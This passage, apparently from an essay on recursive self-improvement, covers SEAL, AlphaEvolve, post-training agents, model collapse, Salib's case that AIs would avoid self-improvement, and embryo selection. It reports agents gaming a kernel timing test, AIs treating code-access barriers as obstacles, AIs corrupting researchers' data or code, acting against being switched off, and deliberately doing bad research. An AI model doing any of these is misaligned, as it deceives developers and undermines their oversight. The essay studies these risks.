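| Nothing new | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and its own statements, before practice at writing them | 39.7 | 41.0 |
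| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and its own statements, after practice (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

After practice, the small model wrote slightly better lessons for itself than GPT-4.1 did. It had become better at learning, which most self-training does not achieve. But most of the benefit came in the first two rounds of practice, and later rounds added less and less. Each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds to test because the program had to train and examine a new copy of the model. Testing the 500 self-edits from two rounds one after another would take about four to six hours. Each test would require more computation with a larger model.

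In a second experiment, on visual puzzles, the model chose how to vary the examples and how fast to learn from them. Its success rate rose from 20 to 72.5 per cent. The test used only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the researchers had picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings.

SEAL's updates also made the model worse at answering questions about earlier passages as it learned from new ones, though the developer can go back to a saved copy.

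*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, but both SEAL and this follow-up study let the model choose only training data and settings. The procedure that turns the data into new weights stays the same, just as a student can improve her notes but not the rules by which her synapses change.

### The training pipeline

An AI system that edits the training pipeline can change those rules. The pipeline is mostly code, so it is as readable as a harness. Changes to it are hard to test because a developer cannot train a new frontier model to check every idea. One solution is to work on a small part of the pipeline that has its own quick test.

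Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that improves programs by repeatedly changing and testing them. A person gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a simple starting program, and an evaluator, which is code that scores proposed solutions. Gemini models then produce altered versions of the program. AlphaEvolve runs and scores each version, and uses the better ones as starting points for further changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the evaluator's scores determining fitness.

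One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel, a small piece of code that chips run over and over. This one multiplies large tables of numbers during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve made it 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5 per cent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version could not have saved more than that.

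Other results had similar limits. AlphaEvolve developed a new rule for assigning jobs to computers, which recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity worldwide. It did so in a simulator built from records of past workloads, and Google then applied the rule to the real machines (*Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, 2026). AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary parts from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips. A year later, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that the payments company Klarna had used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That gain was much bigger than Gemini's, presumably because Google's engineers had left less room for improvement in Gemini.

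Small gains can still add up. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that training algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year, mostly through many small changes. Making training three times as efficient would take about 110 savings of 1 per cent, so a system that reliably found two a week would roughly match that pace. AlphaEvolve also helps to train the Gemini models that it runs on, which creates a real feedback loop. But a model that took 1 per cent less time to train is no better at finding the next saving, unless its developer uses the time saved to make it more capable.

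AI agents can also run whole stages of training. Most research on this concerns post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a huge body of text, when developers teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. *Athanor* (2026) describes post-training as the part of the self-improvement loop that is open to study. It argues that agents now have plenty of plausible ideas but spend most of their time running and checking experiments. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) turned published research into 281 practice tasks that teach models to do post-training.

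*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined 1,338 attempts by agents to post-train a model. The agents could complete the process and fix their own mistakes, and they improved on the starting model on all seven benchmarks. But each agent settled on a strategy before it had any experimental results, and then stuck to it. The researchers gave the agents an experiment journal, a library of techniques and a second agent to diagnose problems. A review before training could change which strategy an agent chose, but the agent still would not switch once training began. These agents can improve a model, but they are much worse at noticing when their method has stopped working.

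### A faster training program

The largest measured gains come from a test described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic asks each model it releases to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again, and the new code must pass the same correctness checks as the old. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Data Science Dojo reports a speedup of nearly 70 times for Claude Mythos 5, released in June.

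The rise in speedup from 3 to 52 times shows that models have become far better, within a year, at a kind of work that AI research needs. It does not mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times faster. As the company points out, the size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was. AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent saving on Gemini, though it came from an older system, suggests that there is much less to gain from code that experts have already tuned. Each Claude model also started from the same slow code, so the rise did not come from models building on their predecessors' speedups.

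The test is easy to score because someone has already decided what to optimise and how to measure it. In real research these decisions can take most of the effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months working out what to ask for. When they saw the results, they kept discovering constraints they had not thought to write down.

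A score can also go up without any real improvement. Srikanth and colleagues asked their agents to write faster kernels, timed each kernel by itself, and then ran the kernels in actual training programs to see how much of the speedup remained. By their measure, the original agent had exploited the timing test in 55 per cent of cases, meaning that its kernels did better on the test than in real use. The rate was 32 per cent for the best self-improved agent and 39 per cent for the one that engineers had built. Nobody had selected for a lower rate, so self-improvement does not always make agents better at gaming tests. But about a third of the self-improved agent's apparent successes still exploited the test, which is a lot for a developer to check.

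When the goal is less precise, results vary more. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how to use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible performance. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

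*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a less successful case. Researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to a major conference, and the papers' authors graded the agents' work. The agents could do the engineering, but they did not recognise when an approach had failed and they needed to start again. This fits the finding that post-training agents stick to their first strategy. The weakness may be temporary, since changing one's mind does not seem harder for a machine than for a person. At present, it limits how far an agent can go without someone redirecting it.

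### Why a model cannot live on its own output

A model trained only to imitate its own output learns nothing new and gradually loses some of what it had learned. Writing their own training data is therefore not enough for models to keep improving without outside help.

Suppose a model can solve a certain kind of problem by two methods, and uses each half the time. It writes 100 solutions, and the next version learns to use each method as often as it appears in them. If 54 of the solutions happen to use the first method, the next version will use it 54 per cent of the time, and its own 100 solutions might move the share to 51 or 60 per cent. The share has no tendency to return to one half. If one method ever fails to appear in a version's solutions, later versions never learn it.

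Variety can be measured as the chance that two solutions picked at random use different methods. With *n* solutions per round, each round multiplies the expected variety by 1 − 1/*n*. With 100 solutions, it halves in about 69 rounds. Larger samples slow the decline but do not stop it. A model's beliefs about the world drift in the same random way if it learns only from its own statements, because nothing corrects them.

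This result depends on the strong assumption that each version learns only from a limited sample of the previous version's output, with no information about which outputs are good. The argument fails if developers keep adding enough fresh data, or if something selects the better outputs. For example, suppose a model solves a problem correctly 20 per cent of the time. It writes 100 solutions, a checker keeps the 20 or so that are right, and the model trains on those. The model should then be right more often, even though it wrote all the training data itself, because the checker added information the model did not have.

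The checker can be software. Running a program gives a model outside information about whether the program works, and proof-checking software does the same for mathematical proofs. A model can therefore learn a great deal about code and mathematics without new human data. Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. The comparison fits pure imitation, but not a loop that includes a reliable test.

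Chen and colleagues found that self-training works where software can check the answers and gets worse where it can't, and that reported gains are larger where the checks are stricter. They cite an influential finding that language models mostly cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. They also describe a study of nine models translating literature. When the models revised their translations, style improved more than accuracy, and the text moved closer to what the revising model would have written itself.

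SEAL has the same limit, since it can only learn to write good self-edits for passages that come with questions and answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions too, while the passage is still in its context. That might work for facts, because the passage would be the outside source. It would help less with judging which research project is worth a month of work, because the only reliable check may be to do the work.

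### The compiler that improves once

Ted Chiang, who doubts that people could reach ever-higher IQs step by step, makes a similar argument about software. A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions that a processor can run. Suppose a programmer writes a new compiler that produces much faster programs than her old one. She has to translate it with the old compiler first, so the new compiler runs slowly. When she then uses it to translate its own source code, she gets a faster version of the same compiler. Repeating this step produces an identical file, so the compiler can improve itself only once.

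A compiler that recompiles itself stops improving because its output depends only on the source code and the translation rules, and running faster changes neither. In AI research, a more capable agent proposes different changes instead of only doing the same work faster. Comparison runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine give direct evidence of this, since agents that could inherit improvements kept finding more after the unchanged original had nearly stopped. An agent also gets new information each time it tests a change, which a compiler does not get from compiling.

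The compiler is still a good model of some improvements to AI. A faster kernel does the same calculation as the slow one, and a second search for savings in it will probably find less. Gains may still shrink in systems that avoid the compiler's limit. In AIDE², the main run and both sets of runs in the ignition test ended with average grades close to 0.78. This may mean that editing the harness could add little more while the model inside stayed the same, although a few noisy runs cannot establish that. If so, a developer could still change the weights or the pipeline, whereas the compiler has nothing else to change.

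### Improvement without self-understanding

Another general argument is that no system can fully understand itself. A complete model of a mind would have to include the model itself, so it would not fit inside the mind. If redesigning a mind requires understanding it completely, no mind can redesign itself.

A system does not have to hold all of itself in view at once to change itself. An agent can read its own code one file at a time, as engineers do with programs that no single person understands. More importantly, redesign does not require complete understanding. Evolution produced the human brain without any. The Gödel machine does need a kind of self-understanding, because it must prove that each change will help, but the Darwin Gödel Machine only has to copy itself, change the copy and test whether the copy does better.

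The best AIDE² agent is an example of progress without understanding. It did better than the agent that the researchers' own engineers understood, but the researchers describe it as complex and hard to interpret, and cannot tell which of its parts are responsible for its success. One of its new features was a rule to stop it from choosing solutions that had scored well by luck. When the researchers checked, the rule had never changed which solution the agent chose.

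Copies are what make this possible, because a developer can delete a failed version and lose only the cost of the test.

But testing is a poor substitute for understanding when the improvements are small. If an agent solves about half of 200 tasks, chance will typically move its score by 3 or 4 percentage points. Showing that one agent is one point better than another could take about 20,000 tasks for each. If most progress in AI comes from many small changes, a system that cannot predict which ones will help must either run very large tests or accept many changes that don't help. Some of those changes may do harm that the test does not measure. Zhang and colleagues warn that a self-editing agent could introduce security flaws while its benchmark score goes up, and that its code could become too complicated for people to oversee.

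## Whether a mind or an institution would want to be changed

A mind that can improve itself may still choose not to. I. J. Good gave little weight to the story about a machine that refuses to design its replacement, but David Chalmers listed unwillingness among the things that could prevent an intelligence explosion. Unlike a lack of tools, unwillingness can end suddenly, and someone more powerful can overrule it.

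### Reluctance to be enhanced

*Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to enhance their social, emotional and cognitive traits. They were much more reluctant to enhance traits they saw as fundamental to who they are, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as the ability to concentrate. *Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement* (Schelle, Faulmüller and colleagues, 2014) describes a part of this work in which 357 American students rated 19 traits. They were fairly willing to improve their memory, but less willing to alter their kindness or empathy.

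This reluctance was easy to shift. When an advertising slogan said a drug would enable a person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it, people no longer preferred to enhance the less fundamental traits. Moral objections predicted whether people wanted a drug to be legal, but not whether they would take it. The drugs were imaginary, so people's real choices might differ.

The traits people least want to change are not the ones that matter most for recursive self-improvement. Someone could refuse every drug that might change her kindness and still become a better researcher by taking drugs for memory and concentration.

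People are also afraid of getting hurt. Grinschgl, Kohlmeier and Neubauer (2026), in *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement*, asked 197 people about several methods. Working-memory training appealed to 178 of them, while 82 would take a drug and 45 would accept a brain implant. When people explained why they would refuse drugs, implants or electrical stimulation, 45 per cent of the answers mentioned health, 35 per cent mentioned safety, and only 8 per cent mentioned that the gain would feel inauthentic or less their own.

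This reluctance cannot have held humans back much, because there have been few effective enhancements to refuse. The drugs barely work, and the training that nearly everyone would accept does not raise intelligence. If a powerful implant did exist, 45 volunteers out of 197 would be more than enough to start with.

### Why institutions resist reform

An institution can change only if the people with power under its present rules agree, or if someone forces them. Those people may lose their positions in a reform even if it makes the institution work better. In *The Prince*, Machiavelli observed that a reformer makes enemies of everyone who does well under the old order, and gets only lukewarm support from those who might do well under the new one.

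Leaders who would lose power under a reform can have good reason to block it, even if they believe it would benefit the institution as a whole. Those who gain from the reform could promise to compensate them, but once the leaders have given up power, they may have no way to enforce the promise.

Outside pressure can overcome an institution's reluctance to change. In 1911, the British House of Lords voted to give up its absolute veto over most legislation, but only after the government threatened to have the king appoint enough new members to outvote the existing ones.

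Constitutions, by contrast, are hard to amend because their founders wanted them to be. An amendment to the United States Constitution normally needs approval from two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states, and only 27 have passed since 1789. Germany's constitution forbids some amendments, including any that would abolish its principles of democracy and human dignity. Without such rules, a temporary majority could rewrite the constitution to keep itself in power. Minorities would also have less reason to accept the constitution, since they could not rely on its terms lasting.

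Founders who make an institution's rules hard to change are protecting their goals from successors they cannot choose, but the same rules also block improvements. The first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, required every state to agree to an amendment. In 1782, Rhode Island's refusal was enough to defeat a plan to let Congress tax imports, even though the national government badly needed money. Reformers later bypassed the rule by writing a new constitution that would take effect when nine of the thirteen states had ratified it.

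The evidence that unwillingness to change has held back self-improvement is stronger for institutions than for individuals. Unwillingness is a weaker explanation of what limits civilisation as a whole, because people who cannot reform an old institution can often found a new one. However, badly run organisations may survive for a long time.

### Why an AI might want to improve

The traditional view is that self-improvement would help an AI achieve almost any goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves unless something counteracts the tendency. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his talk on the paper, was a robot whose goal is to win at chess. If it finds a better algorithm, it will play better in every future game. The same reasoning applies to a robot whose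 goal is to cure diseases or make money.

Omohundro thought it would be hopeless to forbid a robot to change itself. Programmers could block its access to its own code, or make it feel revulsion at the thought of modifying itself. But if self-improvement served its goals, a sufficiently intelligent robot would treat these barriers as problems to solve. It might build a second agent to do the computations it could not do itself. A more recent essay, *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* by If Anyone Builds It, takes the same view: "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will."

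However, the same reasoning gives an AI grounds for caution. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books until a change to its goals makes it want to burn them. By the agent's original values this is a disaster, and the more capable the agent has become, the worse the disaster is. He therefore expected AI systems to study themselves in detail before making changes, and to write down their goals explicitly so that later versions would keep them. He allowed for a few exceptions. For instance, an agent might deliberately acquire a desire for revenge, and let others see it, to deter attacks.

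### Salib's argument that it would hold back

The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, thinks that this need for caution would usually win. His argument goes like this:

1. A highly capable system can have almost any goal. An AI's successor will therefore not automatically share its goals.
2. Survival and resources help with almost any goal. If the successor wants something different, it will compete with the original AI and probably win.
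3. Making a more capable system share its maker's goals is an unsolved problem, known as alignment. It is about as hard for an AI as it is for people.
4. An AI that is able to improve itself will be able to understand steps 1 to 3.
5. It will therefore avoid improving itself until it has solved alignment.

The first three steps take the standard argument that advanced AI could endanger humanity and put a less capable AI in humanity's place. When Salib says an AI fears or wants something, he means only that it acts as if it does.

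Salib argues that training may teach an AI to want something other than what its objective function rewards. This function is the formula that scored the AI's behaviour during training. Because it is code, the AI could copy it into a successor, which might seem to give it an advantage at step 3 over people, whose goals are vague. But the copy might not preserve what the AI had learned to want. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key, and there were always more chests than keys. When researchers put the AI somewhere with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key, although half were useless. It had apparently learned to value the keys themselves.

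Suppose an AI trained to make paper clips has come to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same formula, and the successor discovers that casting clips is faster and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, so it is an improvement by that formula. But the first AI wanted bent metal, so the first AI has failed by its own standards. To pass on its real goal, it would have to find that goal among billions of weights that neither it nor its developers can interpret.

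An AI that edits itself instead of building a separate successor faces the same problem, since further training could change its goals too. It might plan to undo any bad change, but after the change it would judge by its new goals and might not want to. Making exact copies of itself would be safer, but if the AI's goal is to maximise the metal that it personally bends, each copy would compete with it for metal.

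Salib defends step 4 by ranking the three abilities in order of difficulty. Most people can understand why a powerful AI with different goals would be dangerous, far fewer can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. If AI systems acquire these abilities in the same order, they will recognise the danger before they can create it. He predicts that progress will level off when AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

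Step 5 is weaker than it seems, because a risk can be worth taking. Suppose an AI has a 40 per cent chance of achieving its goal as it is. An improved successor would have a 90 per cent chance if it shared the goal, and no chance otherwise. Improvement is then the better bet if the chance that the successor shares the goal is above 40/90, or about 44 per cent. If the AI had only a 5 per cent chance without improving, that threshold would fall to about 6 per cent. Salib's argument therefore works best for an AI that is already likely to achieve its goal and doubts that its successor would share it.

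### Trusting a stronger reasoner

An AI that acts only when it can prove an action is safe also faces a mathematical obstacle to trusting a successor. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) asked how such an AI could approve a successor very similar to itself, which could approve another, and so on, like tiles repeating across a floor.

The AI cannot check all of its successor's decisions in advance, because a more intelligent successor will think of things that it has not. It has to reason more generally:

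1. My successor will do only what it has proved to be safe.
2. Anything my successor proves is true.
3. So everything my successor does will be safe.

The AI cannot prove step 2, even if its successor uses the same axioms and rules of proof. Löb's theorem applies to any proof system that can handle basic arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if this statement is provable in this system, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including that 1 equals 2.

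A consistent AI therefore cannot prove that its own reasoning is always reliable. It cannot prove this about a successor with stronger axioms either, since that successor can prove everything the AI can. It can prove it about a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but these had strange side effects. One required the AI to believe that standard set theory is inconsistent.

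The obstacle disappears if the AI will settle for probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance, which does not require proof. They sketch proofs that certain idealised agents would trust their future selves in this sense. The results are preliminary, and one assumes that the agent believes its own decisions are good, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

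Löb's theorem is thus a problem for something like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but not for systems that accept a change because it did well in tests. Salib's problem is more practical, because an AI might be satisfied with 95 per cent confidence that its successor shares its goals and still have no way to reach that confidence.

### When an AI would improve anyway

An obvious reply to Salib is that many improvements leave an AI's goals unchanged. A faster kernel does the same calculation in less time, and a calculator or a better search tool makes a model more useful without changing its weights. An AI could also run copies of itself that shut down after finishing a task. Salib accepts that faster hardware is relatively low-risk, but argues that building it might require something as conspicuous as a chip factory, and that a mind running at enormous speed might develop new priorities. The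 objection about factories does not apply to better software. If tools alone can take an AI well beyond human ability, the plateau he predicts may never appear.

Competition also weakens the argument. An AI that expects a rival to improve first has less to lose by taking a risk on a successor. Some people reason this way about themselves. One participant told Grinschgl and colleagues that if brain enhancement became normal, they would probably join in to avoid being left behind. This may not be typical, because in a survey of 1,547 German students that Schelle and colleagues describe, fewer than 10 per cent said they would take enhancers if others did.

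Salib hopes that AI systems could agree not to improve themselves, because there might be only a few of them at first, they could show one another their code, and identical copies could predict one another's choices. But as he acknowledges, reading a rival's intentions from its code may require the same understanding of weights that alignment research lacks. The AI systems would also have to stop people from building something better. Salib suggests that they might do so by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code, which would itself be worrying. He adds that AI systems have another reason to obstruct human progress, since developers tend to stop running old models when better ones arrive. But a model that expects to be switched off soon also has more reason to risk creating a successor.

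Some AI systems might not care what goals their successors have. If an agent's only goal is to raise a test score by this evening, it loses nothing when its successor has different goals tomorrow. Developers who want fast progress would tend to keep the agents that cooperate, so even if most agents were cautious, the indifferent ones could do most of the improving. Caution may also be strongest in AIs with subtle, humanlike values, where people need it least, because those AIs might find it harder to check that a successor shares their values than an AI with a simple goal would.

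Finally, a developer can order an improvement whether or not the model wants it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents edited their own code because the surrounding program prompted them to. Salib's argument is about AI systems that choose to improve to achieve their own goals, and he grants that people could push AI beyond human level without that choice. If a model refused to help, its developer could retrain it or use another one. A model that secretly did bad work would be harder to deal with, because most research ideas fail anyway and deliberate failures can look like ordinary ones.

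For now, developers' willingness to improve AI matters more than their models' willingness. Developers have had the same reason to hold back that Salib attributes to AI. In May 2023, the heads of what he calls the three major AI labs signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but their companies went on building more capable models.

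## Generations, from genes and schooling to training runs

Even a society that wanted cleverer people and knew how to breed them would have to wait for the children to grow up. The generation time of a mind is the time between one version and the next that inherits its improvements. It is about 25 years for humans and months for AI models, or much less if only the code around the model changes.

### The breeder's equation

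Farmers have changed their animals enormously just by choosing which ones breed. Geneticists predict how fast this works with the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection

Selection is how far the chosen parents are above the average of their generation, and the response is how far their children are above that same average. Heritability in this equation is the share, from 0 to 1, of the variation in a trait that comes from genes whose effects add up. Only those effects count because parents pass them on reliably.

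Suppose the heritability of IQ is 0.5 and the parents average 115, which is 15 points above the mean. Their children will then average 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 points above the mean. The other 7.5 points disappear because they came from a good upbringing, luck, or combinations of genes that break up when the parents' genes mix.

To get parents with an average IQ of 115, a breeding programme would have to let only about the top 38 per cent of people have children. After a century, or four generations, the population's average might rise by 30 points. That would be a huge change, but it amounts to 0.3 points a year, and the rate would not increase, because a cleverer generation of breeders would still have to wait 25 years for the next generation. The process would become recursive only if the breeders used their extra intelligence to invent a better method of selection.

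Nobody runs a selective breeding programme for humans. It would stop most people from having children, and someone would have to decide whose traits were worth passing on. Governments that practised eugenics in the twentieth century did terrible things. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenics laws, and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000. Even a government with no scruples would have a political problem, because it would have to impose the restrictions at once, and its successors would have to maintain them for generations before anyone saw much benefit.

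### Choosing among embryos

In embryo selection, an IVF clinic fertilises several eggs in the laboratory. It can then read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents choose the embryo with the best score, so this kind of selection does not require anyone to remain childless.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points on average compared with choosing one at random, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper. They assumed that the embryos' genetic potential varies with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten random draws is typically about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, and 1.54 × 7.5 is about 11.5. But the estimate assumes that a clinic can tell which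 embryo is best.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, simulated embryos by combining the genomes of actual people. They then predicted each embryo's IQ with an existing polygenic score that explained 4.3 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability. The best of ten embryos had a predicted advantage of about 3 points over the average. A typical IVF cycle yields only about five usable embryos, which reduces the predicted gain to about 2.5 points.

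In their formula, the gain is roughly proportional to *r* × √(log *n*), where *r*² is the share of the variation in a trait that the score explains and *n* is the number of embryos the couple has. Explaining four times as much of the variation would therefore double the gain, while going from 10 to 1,000 embryos would multiply it by only 1.7.

Most of the uncertainty about a child's IQ would remain. Karavani and colleagues considered an optimistic case in which the score explains 15 per cent of the variation and the parents' own IQs account for the rest of the genetic influence. The chosen child of average parents would then have an expected IQ of about 106, with a 95 per cent range of 88 to 125. The child would still have about a one in four chance of being below the population average.

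Scores have improved since 2019. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* reports a score that explains 16.4 per cent of the variation in fluid intelligence among participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. But a score may predict well partly because it identifies people from advantaged families, which doesn't help to choose between embryos with the same parents. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* found that about half of the scores' power to predict cognitive and educational outcomes came from differences between families.

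Parents can already buy these predictions. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the American company's newest model, announced in September 2026, explains about 19 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability among family members. Nucleus calculates that the best of ten embryos would have a 7.2-point IQ advantage over an average one, which is roughly what the formula predicts for such a score. However, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* calculates that even the best possible score of this kind would add only about 6 points. An earlier analysis, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, put the upper limit at 9.

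| Estimate | IQ points gained from the best of ten embryos | Assumed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 11.5 | Perfect knowledge of which embryo is best |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | 9 | The most that common genetic variants could explain |
| Nucleus, as reported by Radar Digital | 7.2 | The company's 2026 model |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* | 6 | The best possible score of this type |
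| Karavani and colleagues | 3 | A score available in 2019 |

All of these numbers come from calculations, because nobody has followed children selected this way into adulthood. In September 2026, an American advertising watchdog concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. The company disagreed and said it would appeal.

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) advises against any use of polygenic screening to select non-medical traits. In a survey described in Harvard Medical School's *Study Reveals Mixed Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF*, nearly three-quarters of American adults supported screening for the risk of certain health conditions or traits, but only about a third approved of predicting traits unrelated to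 disease. Some opponents object to any such choice. Waters, Graham and colleagues (2025) argue in *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening* that screening stigmatises disability and erodes unconditional love. Richer families could also buy advantages that others cannot afford.

Attitudes to selecting embryos for intelligence might change quickly if the method worked. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* notes that older surveys found only 13 to 28 per cent approval, but that IVF had similarly low approval before the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

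### Many generations in a laboratory

Shulman and Bostrom also discussed a way to avoid waiting for children to grow up. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would do the following:

1. Read the DNA of several embryos and choose the ones with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, within six months or less.
3. Combine the new eggs and sperm to make more embryos.
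4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large.

Ten rounds would take about five years, compared with 250 years for ten ordinary generations. In theory, this could raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations. The main technical obstacle is making working human eggs and sperm from stem cells. The resulting children would also be less closely related to the people who wanted them, and the laboratory would need many donors to avoid inbreeding.

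Iterated embryo selection could make the gain in each human generation much larger, but the first children would still need 20 years or more of growth and schooling before they could help to improve the method. The embryos in the middle rounds never grow up, so nobody can check whether the later ones would become more intelligent people. If the score used to select embryos was partly wrong, ten rounds of selection might build up the error along with the benefit.

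### What the growth of the brain suggests

The slow pace of inheritance does not tell us whether intelligence gets harder to improve as it rises. For evidence about that, Yudkowsky turns to the hominids, the line of apes that includes humans and their extinct relatives. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and he argues that this growth is informative because brains are expensive to run:

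1. Evolution tends to spend the body's energy where it does most for survival and reproduction. If another unit of energy helped more in the immune system than in the brain, natural selection would shift energy away from the brain.
2. Mutations sometimes improve the brain's algorithms, so that a smaller brain can do the same thinking.
3. If further thinking were worth little, or extra neurons added little to it, evolution would then shrink the brain and save the energy.
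4. Hominid brains grew instead.
5. So extra neurons must have added usefully to thought, extra thought must have helped hominids leave descendants, and better algorithms must have made larger brains more worthwhile.

Similarly, when light bulbs become more efficient, people sometimes buy so much more light that their total electricity use goes up. Larger brains could also have made better algorithms more valuable, since each improvement would apply to more neurons. Yudkowsky compares this to a million-dollar innovation that improves all of a firm's processes by 1 per cent, which is a bad investment for a ten-million-dollar company but a very good one for a billion-dollar company.

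Because brains grew only about fourfold, he also concludes that humans became much more capable than their ancestors without a hundredfold increase in hardware. This counts against the theory that each equal step in intelligence needs many times more computing power than the last. If AI is similar, a system could become much more capable using computers that already exist.

The argument assumes that hominids were close to the best balance between the brain and the rest of the body, and that energy stayed about as hard to obtain. If hunting or cooking gave our ancestors more food, they could have supported larger brains even if each added neuron helped less than the one before. Competition between hominids could also explain the growth. Larger brains might have helped individuals outwit rivals, who were evolving larger brains too, and such a race could continue even if the gains in general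 problem-solving were small.

Yudkowsky points out that hominid brains seem to have stopped growing. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, and difficult births do not fully explain why human heads are no bigger, since the mothers of some people with unusually large heads survived childbirth. Either extra neurons had stopped adding much to thought, or extra thought had stopped producing more descendants. As an example of the second possibility, he mentions that John von Neumann had only one child. He concludes that the record shows significant returns to larger brains over much of hominid evolution, but gives very little idea of how large those returns were.

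The fourfold growth took about five million years, or roughly 200,000 generations, so the average increase was less than 0.001 per cent per generation. The breeder's equation shows that strong, deliberate selection could change a trait far faster. But cleverer hominids were no better at producing useful mutations, so gains in intelligence did not make evolution any better at improving brains.

### Every child starts again

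Genes pass on the capacity to learn, but not what the parents learned. The daughter of two mathematicians is born without knowing how to count. Schools and books carry knowledge from one generation to the next, but each child still has to learn it one lesson at a time.

The AI researcher François Chollet cites this dependence on other people as an argument against an intelligence explosion. He says that children who grow up outside human culture do not develop human intelligence, so the brain is only part of what makes people intelligent. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answers that children have always grown up around other people, so evolution had no reason to equip them to develop intelligence alone. That humans need teaching is therefore weak evidence that every mind does.

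This dependence seriously limits humans, even if it is unique to them. One consequence is that as discoveries accumulate, each new researcher has more to learn before reaching the frontier. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. A researcher can study for longer, which leaves less of her career for research, or learn a narrower field, which makes her more dependent on colleagues.

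Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, looked for these effects in American patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century. He found that inventors' age at their first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade. Inventors were also becoming more specialised, with their chance of switching technical fields between patents falling by about 6 per cent per decade. The average team was growing by about 17 per cent per decade, fast enough to double in about 45 years.

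Some of these trends could have other causes. Employers may demand more qualifications than the work needs, and cheap travel and communication make large teams easier to form. Jones therefore also compared fields, using the number of earlier patents that an invention builds on as a measure of how much there is to know. In fields with more to know, inventors were more specialised and worked in larger teams, which his theory explains better than a general change in working habits does. They did not start inventing later than people in other fields, apparently because they specialised instead.

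In a 2010 paper on Nobel prizewinners and great inventors, Jones estimated that those at the end of the twentieth century began producing major ideas about eight years later in life than those at the beginning. The later group did not make up for the delay by being more productive at older ages. The burden of knowledge therefore seems to have slowed human research, and it may be one reason why discoveries take more researchers than they used to. But an extra eight years over a century is a gradual change, and it is small compared with the two decades that any child needs to become an adult researcher.

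### Copying a model and training the next one

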